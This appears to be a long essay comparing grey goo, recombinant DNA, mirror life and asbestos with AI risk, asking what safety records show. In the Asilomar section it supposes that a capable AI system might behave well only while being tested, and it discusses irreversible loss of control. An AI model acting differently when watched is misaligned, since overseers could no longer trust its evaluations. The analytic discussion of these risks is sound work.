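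Repeated doubling makes the idea frightening. Suppose a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and the number of machines doubles every hour. After 100 doublings, or just over four days, they would weigh more than a trillion tonnes, roughly as much as everything alive on Earth. Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The arithmetic leaves out how the machines would find energy and materials, or spread across oceans. Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* was a first attempt to quantify the problem.

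### Joy's warning

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine, brought the fear to a wide audience in April 2000. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves, whereas "a bomb is blown up only once". Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and large facilities, but he thought knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, so small groups would be able to cause mass destruction. Joy wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that their development was inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better response.

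Joy had been less worried some years earlier, when physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. Then, in 1999, a physicist told him that electronic circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough needed for assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". The news about circuits was weak evidence for this, because a molecule that switches a current on and off can't build anything, including a copy of itself.

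No one had built an assembler when the twenty years ended in 2020. In the same essay, Joy thought that growing computer power might make intelligent robots possible by 2030, a forecast that now looks much more accurate.

### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he argued that a machine that controlled every atom in a reaction would need many "fingers". Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced four letters in which Drexler and Smalley debated the matter for the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

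Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, and they would not need fingers, just as enzymes and ribosomes don't. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel, copper or crystals of silicon. If Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley wrote, chemists had failed to find it for centuries.

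Drexler then explained that his designs contained no enzymes and were more like factories. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together at the right angle and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He thought the reactions that would work reliably were bound to make up "a very, very short list".

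Experiments would have to show how long that list is, and neither of them had the results. Smalley inferred from Drexler's failure to supply a working method that Drexler secretly agreed with him, which doesn't follow. Drexler said his technical analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny, but an unrefuted design on paper is still far from a working machine. A writer in The New Atlantis thought nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

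Physics World took a position between these two, and it seems to be the best of the three. It held that Drexler's approach broke no law of physics but was the least likely route to advanced nanotechnology. At that scale, surrounding molecules constantly shake everything and surfaces stick together, so cogs and bearings that work at ordinary sizes would jostle and jam. Cells have evolved to exploit these conditions. For the same reason, the article advised readers to stop worrying about grey goo, since engineers would find it very hard to outdo organisms refined by billions of years of evolution. It acknowledged that evolution may not always find the best solution.

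Each man also worried about the effect of the other's claims. Smalley feared that talk of disaster would turn the public against nanotechnology. He had recently read 30 essays by schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and he told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children". Drexler thought that false assurances would end in a backlash, and that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming itself. These concerns may be good reasons to care whether the technology is possible, but they are not evidence either way.

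### Factories that could not run wild

In a 2004 paper called *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. A factory the size of a desktop printer could use small robot arms fixed inside it and run on purified raw materials. An arm removed from the factory would be inert, like a light bulb taken out of its socket.

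The plan still allowed some copying, since Drexler had said in his 2003 letter that such factories could build more factories. But the new design could not move about, feed on natural materials or mutate, and grey goo would need to do at least the first two. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone might still build a runaway replicator on purpose, though they thought it would be very difficult and there would be little incentive to do it, and they wanted a ban on anything resembling one. They were more worried that the factories could make ordinary, non-replicating weapons in huge numbers and set off an arms race.

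*Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, traces this approach to his 1992 technical book. If so, Joy was alarmed in 2000 by a design that Drexler had begun to replace eight years earlier. People can thus keep fearing a predicted disaster after the engineering plan behind it has changed.

Other people who studied extinction were also shifting their attention away from accidents. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave a rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly die out, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth. Bostrom thought engineers could prevent accidents by, for example, making the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature.

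### The 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford still rated nanotechnology and AI as equal risks in an informal survey. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported their median estimates of what would happen before 2100.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
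| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The respondents considered nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction. For AI, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, which suggests that many respondents expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone.

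The sample was small and far from representative. Everyone in it had chosen to attend a four-day conference about catastrophes, where, according to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, speaker after speaker described how billions of people might die. Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people answered, and they left out blank answers that may have meant zero. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", but many readers seem to have given them more weight than that. Michael Aird, who compiled the *Database of existential risk estimates*, bet that most of his readers had come across these figures, and believed that they had influenced his choice of career. He also quoted two researchers who called the estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable".

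Eighteen years without a disaster are hardly any evidence against the 5% figure for nanotech weapons. If the risk were spread evenly up to 2100, there would have been a 99% chance of reaching 2026 without an extinction.

The figure also combines two guesses that the survey did not separate: whether anyone would build such weapons, and whether the weapons would then kill everyone. Someone might have reached 5% by giving the weapons a 50% chance of existing by 2100 and a 10% chance of causing extinction if they did. If that person now thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone will build them, the estimate falls to 0.5%, even though the person has learned nothing about how deadly the weapons would be. The same kind of revision can raise the estimate for AI. Someone who once gave superintelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2100, and now gives it 90%, should raise an extinction estimate of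 5% to 9% if nothing else has changed.

### Why there has been no grey goo

Assemblers may be impossible, they may be possible but nobody has managed to build one, or caution may have steered researchers away from them. These explanations can overlap, but they have very different implications for AI.

If assemblers are impossible, there was never any danger of grey goo. But we would know that from chemistry, and the years without a disaster would add no evidence. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, so they did calculations to check before testing it. Bostrom says we now know this was physically impossible, but he still counts it as a risk at the time because people have to decide based on what they know. By that standard, it was reasonable to investigate grey goo in 1986 even if Smalley was right. The impossibility of assemblers wouldn't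 show that dangerous AI can't exist or can't escape control, so the same reassurance about AI would need a separate argument.

Suppose instead that assemblers are possible but nobody has built one. There would then have been forty years without grey goo whether assemblers would be harmless or would destroy the biosphere, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the bridge that had carried only vans. With no trials, the rule of succession just returns its starting assumption, a 1 in 2 chance of disaster on the first trial.

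A quick check for this problem is whether the promised benefits arrived. Nobody has received the near-immortality or the pollution-free factories that Drexler described, and *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* observes that the word has dropped out of ordinary conversation. The benefits and the disaster depended on the same machine, so the absence of both suggests that the machine was never built, rather than that it turned out to be safe. Many of the promised benefits of AI, by contrast, have arrived.

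Joy was wrong about assemblers, which is a fair reason to be more sceptical when someone predicts that a dangerous technology is 20 years away. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the technology would be dangerous once it arrived.

Some evidence supports the third explanation, caution. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes how researchers connected with the Foresight Institute discussed safeguards through the 1990s and turned them into formal guidelines in 1999 and 2000. But these guidelines restrained people from building something they didn't know how to build. Governments did not take up Joy's proposal to abandon the research. American lawmakers funded nanotechnology generously, and according to *The New Atlantis* they believed they were investing in Drexler's vision.

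In his letters to Smalley, Drexler blamed the "dangerous illusion" that assemblers were infeasible for holding back American work. Physics World said that no strong economic pressure was driving the research. The most likely explanation is therefore that assemblers were very hard to build and few people with money saw a reason to try. Neither reason applies to AI, which companies are spending enormous sums to improve. If caution played a part, the example supports taking precautions with AI while there is still time, as some geneticists did with their own research in the 1970s.

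### The hazards of ordinary nanoparticles

Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" for assemblers, but other researchers soon applied it to almost any work with structures between 1 and 100 billionths of a metre across. *NNI at 20 years*, a review of the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, puts worldwide revenue from products that depend on this broader kind of nanotechnology at about $3 trillion by 2020. Those products are evidence about the safety of small particles and coatings, but not about the safety of machines that copy themselves.

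Small particles posed a more ordinary danger. A material that is harmless in bulk can become toxic when finely divided, because it may react differently and get into the body more easily. Physics World gave the example of chrysotile asbestos, a mineral that is harmless in flat sheets but has killed many people in the form of tiny tubes. Carbon nanotubes are likewise rolled-up sheets of graphite, which is not itself toxic. In 2004 there was no definitive evidence that nanotubes were dangerous. The article recommended handling them with care but did not recommend a general ban on nanoparticles, which would also have covered milk because milk contains them. Ten years later, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

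Research on these hazards was slow. In *Late lessons from early warnings for nanotechnology*, Hansen, Maynard and colleagues (2008) complained that barriers between disciplines and institutions were hindering collaboration on risk research and on health and environmental monitoring. A Greenpeace campaigner quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017) wished that people had spent less time worrying about "the 'ology'" and more time working out what was actually dangerous, and added, "We probably lost ten years because of this."

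The campaigner objected to treating nanotechnology as a single thing to be for or against, when a nanotube and a sunscreen need separate safety tests. This complaint was broader than the claim that grey goo distracted people from toxic particles. People also disagreed about what grey goo was distracting them from. Phoenix and Drexler thought it drew attention away from weapons made by molecular factories, though nobody has built such weapons or grey goo.

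Critics of AI risk similarly complain that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI is already causing. Nanotechnology shows that this can be a problem when the same regulators and researchers have to deal with both. But harm from today's AI doesn't make a later loss of control less likely, just as the toxicity of nanotubes doesn't affect whether an assembler would be dangerous.

### Maynard and Dudley's lessons for AI

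Andrew Maynard, who co-wrote the 2008 complaint, later took a more favourable view of how people had handled nanotechnology. Writing in The Conversation in 2023, Maynard and Sean Dudley recalled that the field had faced protests, worries about jobs and a bombing campaign against researchers. In response, governments and scientists brought in activists, social scientists and others from outside the field, and agreed on standards through bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A 2003 US law made broad participation part of the national programme.

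Maynard and Dudley think AI needs the same treatment soon, because early decisions set a technology's course for decades. They criticised the White House for consulting mainly the heads of AI companies, and the Senate for relying on technical experts. They argue that people who don't understand how a technology works can often understand very well how it would affect them.

This is sensible advice for harms that affected people can recognise, such as lost jobs or unsafe products. It is less clear whether following it explains nanotechnology's good record. Nobody knows what would have happened without the consultations, and most nanomaterials may not have been very dangerous. Maynard also helped to lead the US government's work on these risks, and people tend to judge a process more kindly once things have turned out well. In 2008, when many of the same institutions were in place, he said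 of nanotechnology that "we are not there yet". Consultation also cannot be credited with preventing grey goo, because nobody had an assembler to regulate.

Maynard and Dudley acknowledge that the details of the two technologies are "a world apart". The most important difference for the reassurance argument is that advanced AI exists and is improving, while the assembler never got beyond drawings and calculations. AI's clean record comes from systems that people have actually used, so it is better evidence about those systems than nanotechnology's record was about assemblers. A system able to escape human control permanently may still be as hypothetical as the assembler was in 1986. But Drexler's critics could doubt that anyone would find a way to start building his machine, whereas AI developers already have working systems and improve them with every new model.

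## Genetic engineering: fifty years after the moratorium

Recombinant DNA is a better example for the reassurance argument than nanotechnology, because scientists have used it for fifty years. The epidemics that some of them feared have not happened. R1 holds, and R2 holds for most kinds of experiment. R3 is disputed, because the safety rules may have prevented a disaster or there may never have been much danger.

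### From a telephone call to national guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to bacterial genes. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the virus made people nervous because it caused tumours in hamsters and vaccine makers had found it in some batches of polio vaccine. After Berg's student Janet Mertz mentioned the work on a summer course, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. The bacterium that most laboratories used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so a strain with tumour genes might infect people. Berg consulted other colleagues and decided not to put the combined DNA into bacteria.

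Laboratory habits at the time gave some reason to worry. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy, recalls that many molecular biologists had barely learned to handle germs. They worked with viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with a cotton plug as the only barrier.

By 1973 a new method had made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments voluntarily. Many protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all complied. About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under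 strict precautions.

The NIH turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, from the practices of an ordinary hospital laboratory up to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the middle of its three levels, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside it. The guidelines also prohibited some experiments.

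At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. By the end of that year, Berg had concluded that the evidence did not support his original fear. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and kept revising them about every three months. By 1983, Talbot reports, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones (copies of a piece of combined DNA, grown in cells), and nobody had demonstrated a hazard.

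### Testing the feared hazard

One of the main fears was that a gut microbe carrying DNA from a cancer virus might in principle spread cancer from one animal to another. To test this, virologists at the NIH planned to put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice, into bacteria and see whether the bacteria could make animals ill.

In May 1977 an infant living in Frederick, Maryland, where the laboratory was, became the plaintiff in a lawsuit to stop the test, and the NIH agreed to wait until it had finished an environmental assessment. A federal judge then let the experiment go ahead in *Mack v. Califano* (Smith, 1978). He reasoned that the bacteria were unlikely to escape from a laboratory with the highest level of containment, that they would die if they did, and that nobody had ever linked the virus to human disease. None of these reasons depended on the result being reassuring.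 The virologists had found a way to test the danger on mice with little risk to people.

They published their results in 1979. Mice that swallowed or were injected with live bacteria containing the viral DNA did not become infected. Some purified forms of the combined DNA did infect animals, but much less readily than the virus itself.

Critics objected to the choice of bacteria. In Grist's account, the obvious scientific choice was the worst case, a strain likely to thrive inside the test animals, but the virologists also had political worries and used a weakened one. Some animals still developed tumours. Because the rules required weakened strains, using one was a sensible way to test whether laboratories that followed the rules were safe, but a poor way to find out whether a hardy strain would be dangerous.

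Even so, this was much better evidence than anyone ever had about grey goo, because people had identified a mechanism and researchers had tried to make it work.

### The preparedness paradox

If people take precautions and no disaster follows, the precautions may have prevented it, or there may have been nothing to prevent. The better the precautions work, the harder it is to show afterwards that anyone needed them. This difficulty is known as the *preparedness paradox*.

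A *Nautilus* essay from about 2015 asks whether anxiety about AI is just the usual fate of a promising technology. It describes the biochemists who wanted to ban recombinant DNA as "conclusively on the wrong side of history", then in the next sentence credits biologists' extreme care with preventing the doom those biochemists had prophesied. If care prevented the doom, the biochemists were right about the danger and wrong only about whether people could manage it.

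A clean record under strict rules can't settle whether the clones were harmless, but it can become much stronger evidence if it continues after the rules are relaxed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one clone in 100,000 would start an outbreak if nothing contained it, and that strict containment prevents 99.9% of those outbreaks. A million clones would then have a 99% chance of causing no outbreak, so their record would look almost exactly like that of harmless clones. If the rules were relaxed until they prevented only half of the outbreaks, the chance that the next million clones caused none would fall below 1%.

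After 1978, the NIH lowered the containment levels and exempted whole classes of experiments while the amount of work grew, yet no epidemic followed. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, so containment had never been quite as good as it looked. Biologists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the laboratory's combinations were less novel than they had seemed. The main reason ordinary experiments caused no disaster is therefore probably that the danger was small.

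That conclusion doesn't extend to every possible experiment. Officials first relaxed the rules for the work that seemed safest. By the rule of three, a million clones without harm would put the risk below 3 in a million per clone, but only if they were independent trials and representative of all the clones someone might make. Most of the early work used the same feeble strain of *E. coli*, and the guidelines let hardly anyone do the experiments that looked most dangerous, so the clean record is weak evidence about those experiments.

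Precautions can also delay the evidence that would show whether they are necessary. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson says the restrictions agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The polyoma test, for example, needed the most secure kind of laboratory and had to wait for a court ruling.

### Were the scientists wrong to worry?

It can be reasonable to act on a fear that turns out to be mistaken. Some biologists thought at the time that the danger was small, and they turned out to be right about the ordinary experiments. Bernard Davis argued from natural selection that a bacterium with foreign genes would usually be at a disadvantage against its wild relatives. *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, a 1977 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, argued that evolution and epidemiology already provided a good deal of guidance.

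LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, thinks the caution was still prudent. He argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and that the dangers of working with infectious microbes and tumour viruses were already well known. He estimates that Asilomar and the advisory committee delayed the research by two or three years at most.

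Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She also notes that the people who called for caution didn't necessarily think a disaster was likely. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% and asks for a short delay hasn't made a false prediction if nothing happens. This matters for R1 because anyone counting failed predictions should first check whether each warning was a prediction or only a request for care.

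Judging by Walters's estimate, the caution seems to have done fairly little harm, although a two-year delay is serious if it holds up a medicine. How large and how well supported a danger must be to justify such a delay is a separate question about precaution.

### Engineered crops

Farmers grow engineered crops outdoors, so laboratory containment can't explain the crops' safety record. By 2016 these crops covered about 12% of the world's cropland. *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a report published that year by the US National Academies, reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that food from engineered crops was riskier to eat than food from conventionally bred ones. It also compared long-term health trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten engineered food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten little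 of it. Rates of cancer, obesity and several other conditions showed no pattern suggesting that the crops had caused harm.

This is a lot of exposure, but to a narrow range of products. Most of the crops were engineered to resist insects, tolerate weedkillers, or both, so the committee's findings are weaker evidence about plants with very different traits. Comparisons between whole countries could also miss a small or slow effect. The committee did find one serious problem. Farmers had relied so heavily on a few weedkillers that many weeds had evolved resistance to them. People had predicted this, and it happened gradually enough for farmers to see it and respond.

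### Escapes and other harms

Laboratories have also had failures that a list of false alarms leaves out. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of smallpox after working above a laboratory that studied the virus. The disease had already disappeared from nature. Nautilus reports several American lapses in 2014. Someone found old vials of smallpox in a cardboard box in a government laboratory, workers at the Centers for Disease Control mishandled live anthrax, and a dangerous flu virus contaminated a shipment of a mild one.

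These incidents weaken the claim that biologists' care explains recombinant DNA's clean record, because the same kinds of institutions made basic mistakes with microbes they knew to be deadly. They aren't evidence that recombinant DNA is dangerous, since the microbes were natural.

Engineered viruses have escaped control too. Stang, Petrasch-Parwez and colleagues (2009), in *Unintended spread of a biosafety level 2 recombinant retrovirus*, traced one that had spread through laboratory cell cultures. A chance observation under an electron microscope first revealed it, and they point out that no laboratory can screen for every possible contaminant. There have therefore probably been more escapes than anyone has reported. This is mildly reassuring for the preparedness paradox, because if engineered organisms sometimes get out unnoticed and nobody falls ill, something other than containment must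 be keeping people safe.

Genetic engineering has also caused a death that had little to do with the fears of 1974. Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in 1999 in a University of Pennsylvania trial that used an engineered virus to carry genes into patients. *Nautilus*'s statement that innumerable experiments have had no hazardous repercussions is therefore wrong. But genetic engineering has not caused an epidemic, and that is the part of the record the reassurance argument relies on.

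### Mirror life

The most recent call for restraint in biology concerns mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in February 2019 and picked mirror bacteria as an exciting idea for the US National Science Foundation to fund.

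Five years later an international group of scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life themselves, asked people not to create it. They warned in *Science* in December 2024 that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, and said they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species" (quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). That wording doesn't give a probability. There is also reason to doubt the danger, because the nutrients that mirror bacteria could use are fairly scarce in nature, though The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that a lack of predators might make up for this.

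Restraint has gained support since then. At a 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, nobody argued that the benefits of making mirror life would outweigh the risks. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and that two American funders said they would not pay for such work. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed that countries start with an international code of conduct and that governments take stronger action later. The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

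According to Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the parts. Some of these parts have uses of their own, since mirror-image molecules might make good medicines. People who want to prevent mirror bacteria therefore have to decide which earlier steps to allow.

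For now the lack of a mirror-life disaster is no evidence of safety because, as with the assembler, nobody has built it. If everyone keeps to the moratorium, the lack of a disaster will never be evidence of safety. In 2075 somebody may well put mirror life on a list of scares that came to nothing, but readers won't be able to tell from the list whether the scientists who warned about it in 2024 were wrong or prevented a catastrophe.

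Restraint is also unusually easy with mirror life. *The Biologist* reports that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and most of the medical benefits don't require a living mirror cell. Giving up advanced AI would mean giving up products that already exist and earn money. The mirror life case shows that scientists can agree to stop before a capability arrives, but it is a poor guide to how hard it would be to stop developing AI.

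### Grace's comparison with AI

Grace wrote her 2015 study to find out whether efforts to prepare for dangerous AI were unrealistically ambitious. She chose six features that might make such efforts unlikely to succeed and checked whether Asilomar had them too.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI risk, as Grace saw it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the danger | Partly new, but similar to known germs and invasive species | More novel |
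| Concern among leading scientists | Strong, though disputed | Weaker and more mixed |
| Complexity of the prediction | Complex and speculative | Similar |
| Usefulness of the precautions if the danger is unreal | Low, except for better laboratory safety | Mixed |
| Chances to learn from mistakes | Few | Few |
| Time until the danger | Immediate | Fifteen years or more, in most work on AI risk |

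She thought the comparison fitted worst in the last row. Asilomar dealt with experiments that scientists were ready to do that year, and its organisers gave little thought to anything more than a few years away.

Two of these differences have since shrunk. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, backed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People now also worry about systems that companies are already training. Asilomar is therefore a closer precedent than when Grace examined it, at least for how experts can respond to a warning. The precedent does not show that the warning about AI is correct, and by her account the dangers that Asilomar addressed were "close to non-existent".

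Her most useful question is whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. She imagines dangerous microbes that escape about once a month, and safety rules that halve the rate. The rules would halve the harm if the microbes caused a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by about a month. This supports Yampolskiy's side of the dispute over countermeasures, because rules that only made failures rarer would achieve little against an irreversible loss of control over AI.

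She also doubts that the scientists would have given up the whole field if it had looked too dangerous. They wanted to get on with their experiments and avoid government regulation, and many of them disliked restrictions on science in principle. Asilomar tested only whether researchers would accept a short delay and some inconvenient rules, which is much less than abandoning the most exciting work of their careers.

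The polyoma experiment suggests another difference between genetic engineering and AI. Biologists became more confident after 1977 in large part because they had tested for hazards. AI developers can't rely on testing as much, because a capable system, unlike a bacterium, might behave well only because it is being tested.

### A pause that held and one that did not

AI safety campaigners have used Asilomar's name as well as its example. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, held a conference there and published 23 "Asilomar AI Principles". In March 2023 it cited them in an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* treats recombinant DNA as a precedent for "speed bumps" in AI development,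 but does not say that a complete pause is the only solution.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but AI development seemed to speed up. Elon Musk signed it and then founded an AI company. In 1974, by contrast, a letter from a small committee was enough to halt the experiments it listed.

The scientists of 1974 had several advantages. There were few of them, they mostly knew one another, and the NIH paid for most of the American research and could withhold its money. The pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. Any danger would also have reached the researchers first. Berg held back partly because he couldn't be sure he and his staff were safe.

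Most leading AI developers work for companies that compete with one another. Berg warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominated a field, it would "simply be too late" for this kind of self-government. Scientists, lawyers and ethicists who met in 2000 to reconsider Asilomar also concluded that commercial interests had made the original model unsuitable.

The history of biotechnology is a little more encouraging. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none, so the NIH guidelines never became binding on private companies nationwide. Grace nevertheless reports that industry widely followed them. Companies had reason to fear that Congress would legislate if they didn't, and the rules were soon cheap to follow. By contrast, an AI company that stopped training new models could lose its market to a competitor within months.

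### Is biological risk the wrong comparison?

Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, argues that the differences between biological risk and AI risk matter more than the similarities, and gives three. First, pathogens attack bodies, which have evolved defences, while AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, the economy, politics or the law, few of which were built to withstand it. Second, governments already spend heavily on health and have a treaty against biological weapons, while the means of limiting harm from AI were mostly theoretical. Third, biologists have standards for handling dangerous microbes and reporting outbreaks, while AI developers in 2024 had no agreed rules about what to report or to whom.

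If all this is right, biology's good record is less reassuring about AI than it seems. The safeguards behind that record took decades to build, and R4 fails to the extent that AI lacks them. But the first point is weaker than it looks. Evolved defences and a large health budget did not stop COVID-19 from killing millions of people. An AI system with many ways to do harm may also have many ways to fail visibly on a small scale first, which would give people some warning.

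In the comments, a reader called Steve objected to asking whether biological risk is a good analogy for AI risk. He compared it to asking whether he and Manheim were alike. Their anatomy is similar but their taste in films may not be, so the answer depends on what someone wants to infer. He worried that people would use the essay's title to dismiss sound arguments. For example, the slow response to COVID-19 is some evidence that governments can neglect a danger after a loud warning, even if a virus has little in common with a computer program.

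Manheim largely accepted such uses. He objected to the bare claim that AI poses uncontrollable risks "like pathogens do" or needs the same regulation. Steve's approach is better, and it agrees with Bartha's test for a critical disanalogy. In an argument about whether researchers will observe a pause, the difference in who employs them is critical, while the difference between cells and software hardly matters.

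### The people and subjects Asilomar left out

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object on political grounds to using Asilomar as a model. The scientists who wanted to do the research chose who would attend, decided which questions counted and wrote the rules, leaving the public to accept the result. Blue and Hogan think the 2017 AI conference repeated these faults and added new ones. Rich technology companies and their allies had a financial interest in the outcome, leading critics of the industry were absent, and talk of distant catastrophes distracted from harms such as surveillance and discrimination.

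They also argue that the biologists of 1975 discussed laboratory safety, which they understood, while the AI conference speculated about unknown future dangers. This exaggerates the difference. Grace found that the scientists at Asilomar often called their own concerns speculative, and that most of them probably lacked the training in infectious disease needed to judge the risks.

One American city did let ordinary residents decide whether recombinant DNA research should go ahead. In 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop the work at Harvard. Time's *Doomsday* reported his warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory". The city appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. Talbot writes that none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of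 testimony, the board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions.

This is a single case, but it suggests that the public can handle a technical question and needn't be more fearful than the experts. It also suggests that wider participation would not have changed the safety rules of 1975 very much, though it might have changed the agenda. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings, two subjects that worried many people outside the laboratories. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes a meeting on mirror life with a broader guest list, which included ethicists, biosafety officers and congressional staff as well as scientists.

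The Asilomar conference did not consider weapons, which limits what the clean record can show about AI. Its guidelines, the polyoma test and the millions of clones all concerned accidents. David Baltimore, one of the conference's organisers, told Grace that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, which may explain why nobody has caused an epidemic with an engineered microbe. That was the state of biology in 2015, and it could change. The history of recombinant DNA is therefore fairly good evidence that experts can overestimate the risk of accidents with a new technology, but it is much weaker evidence about misuse and no evidence about a technology that might act against its makers.

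## False alarms, ignored warnings and the choice of comparison class

Levees, nanotechnology and recombinant DNA are only three cases, and each became popular because it suits one side of the argument. A count of many past warnings should show more accurately how often warnings come true. But the people who choose which warnings to count usually know how each case ended, and that can affect their choices.

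### Warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) tells the histories of 14 hazards that governments treated as harmless until evidence of damage appeared.

The response to asbestos took the longest. As Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. A year later a London doctor saw a 33-year-old patient who said that ten people had worked in his room and he was the only one still alive. Nobody checked his story, and a government inquiry in 1906 left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Britain regulated the dust in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions before 1969, and it did not ban white asbestos until 1998. By then researchers expected asbestos to kill between 250,000 and 400,000 people in western Europe over the next 35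 years.

The delay was partly due to how slowly asbestos diseases develop. Lung cancer typically appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathed the dust, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. Whenever factories improved their dust control, people had to wait another two decades to learn whether the new conditions were safe. A British study published in 1930 found asbestosis, a lung disease, in 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the industry and in none with less than four. A study of only the newer workers would have found no asbestosis, however many workers it included.

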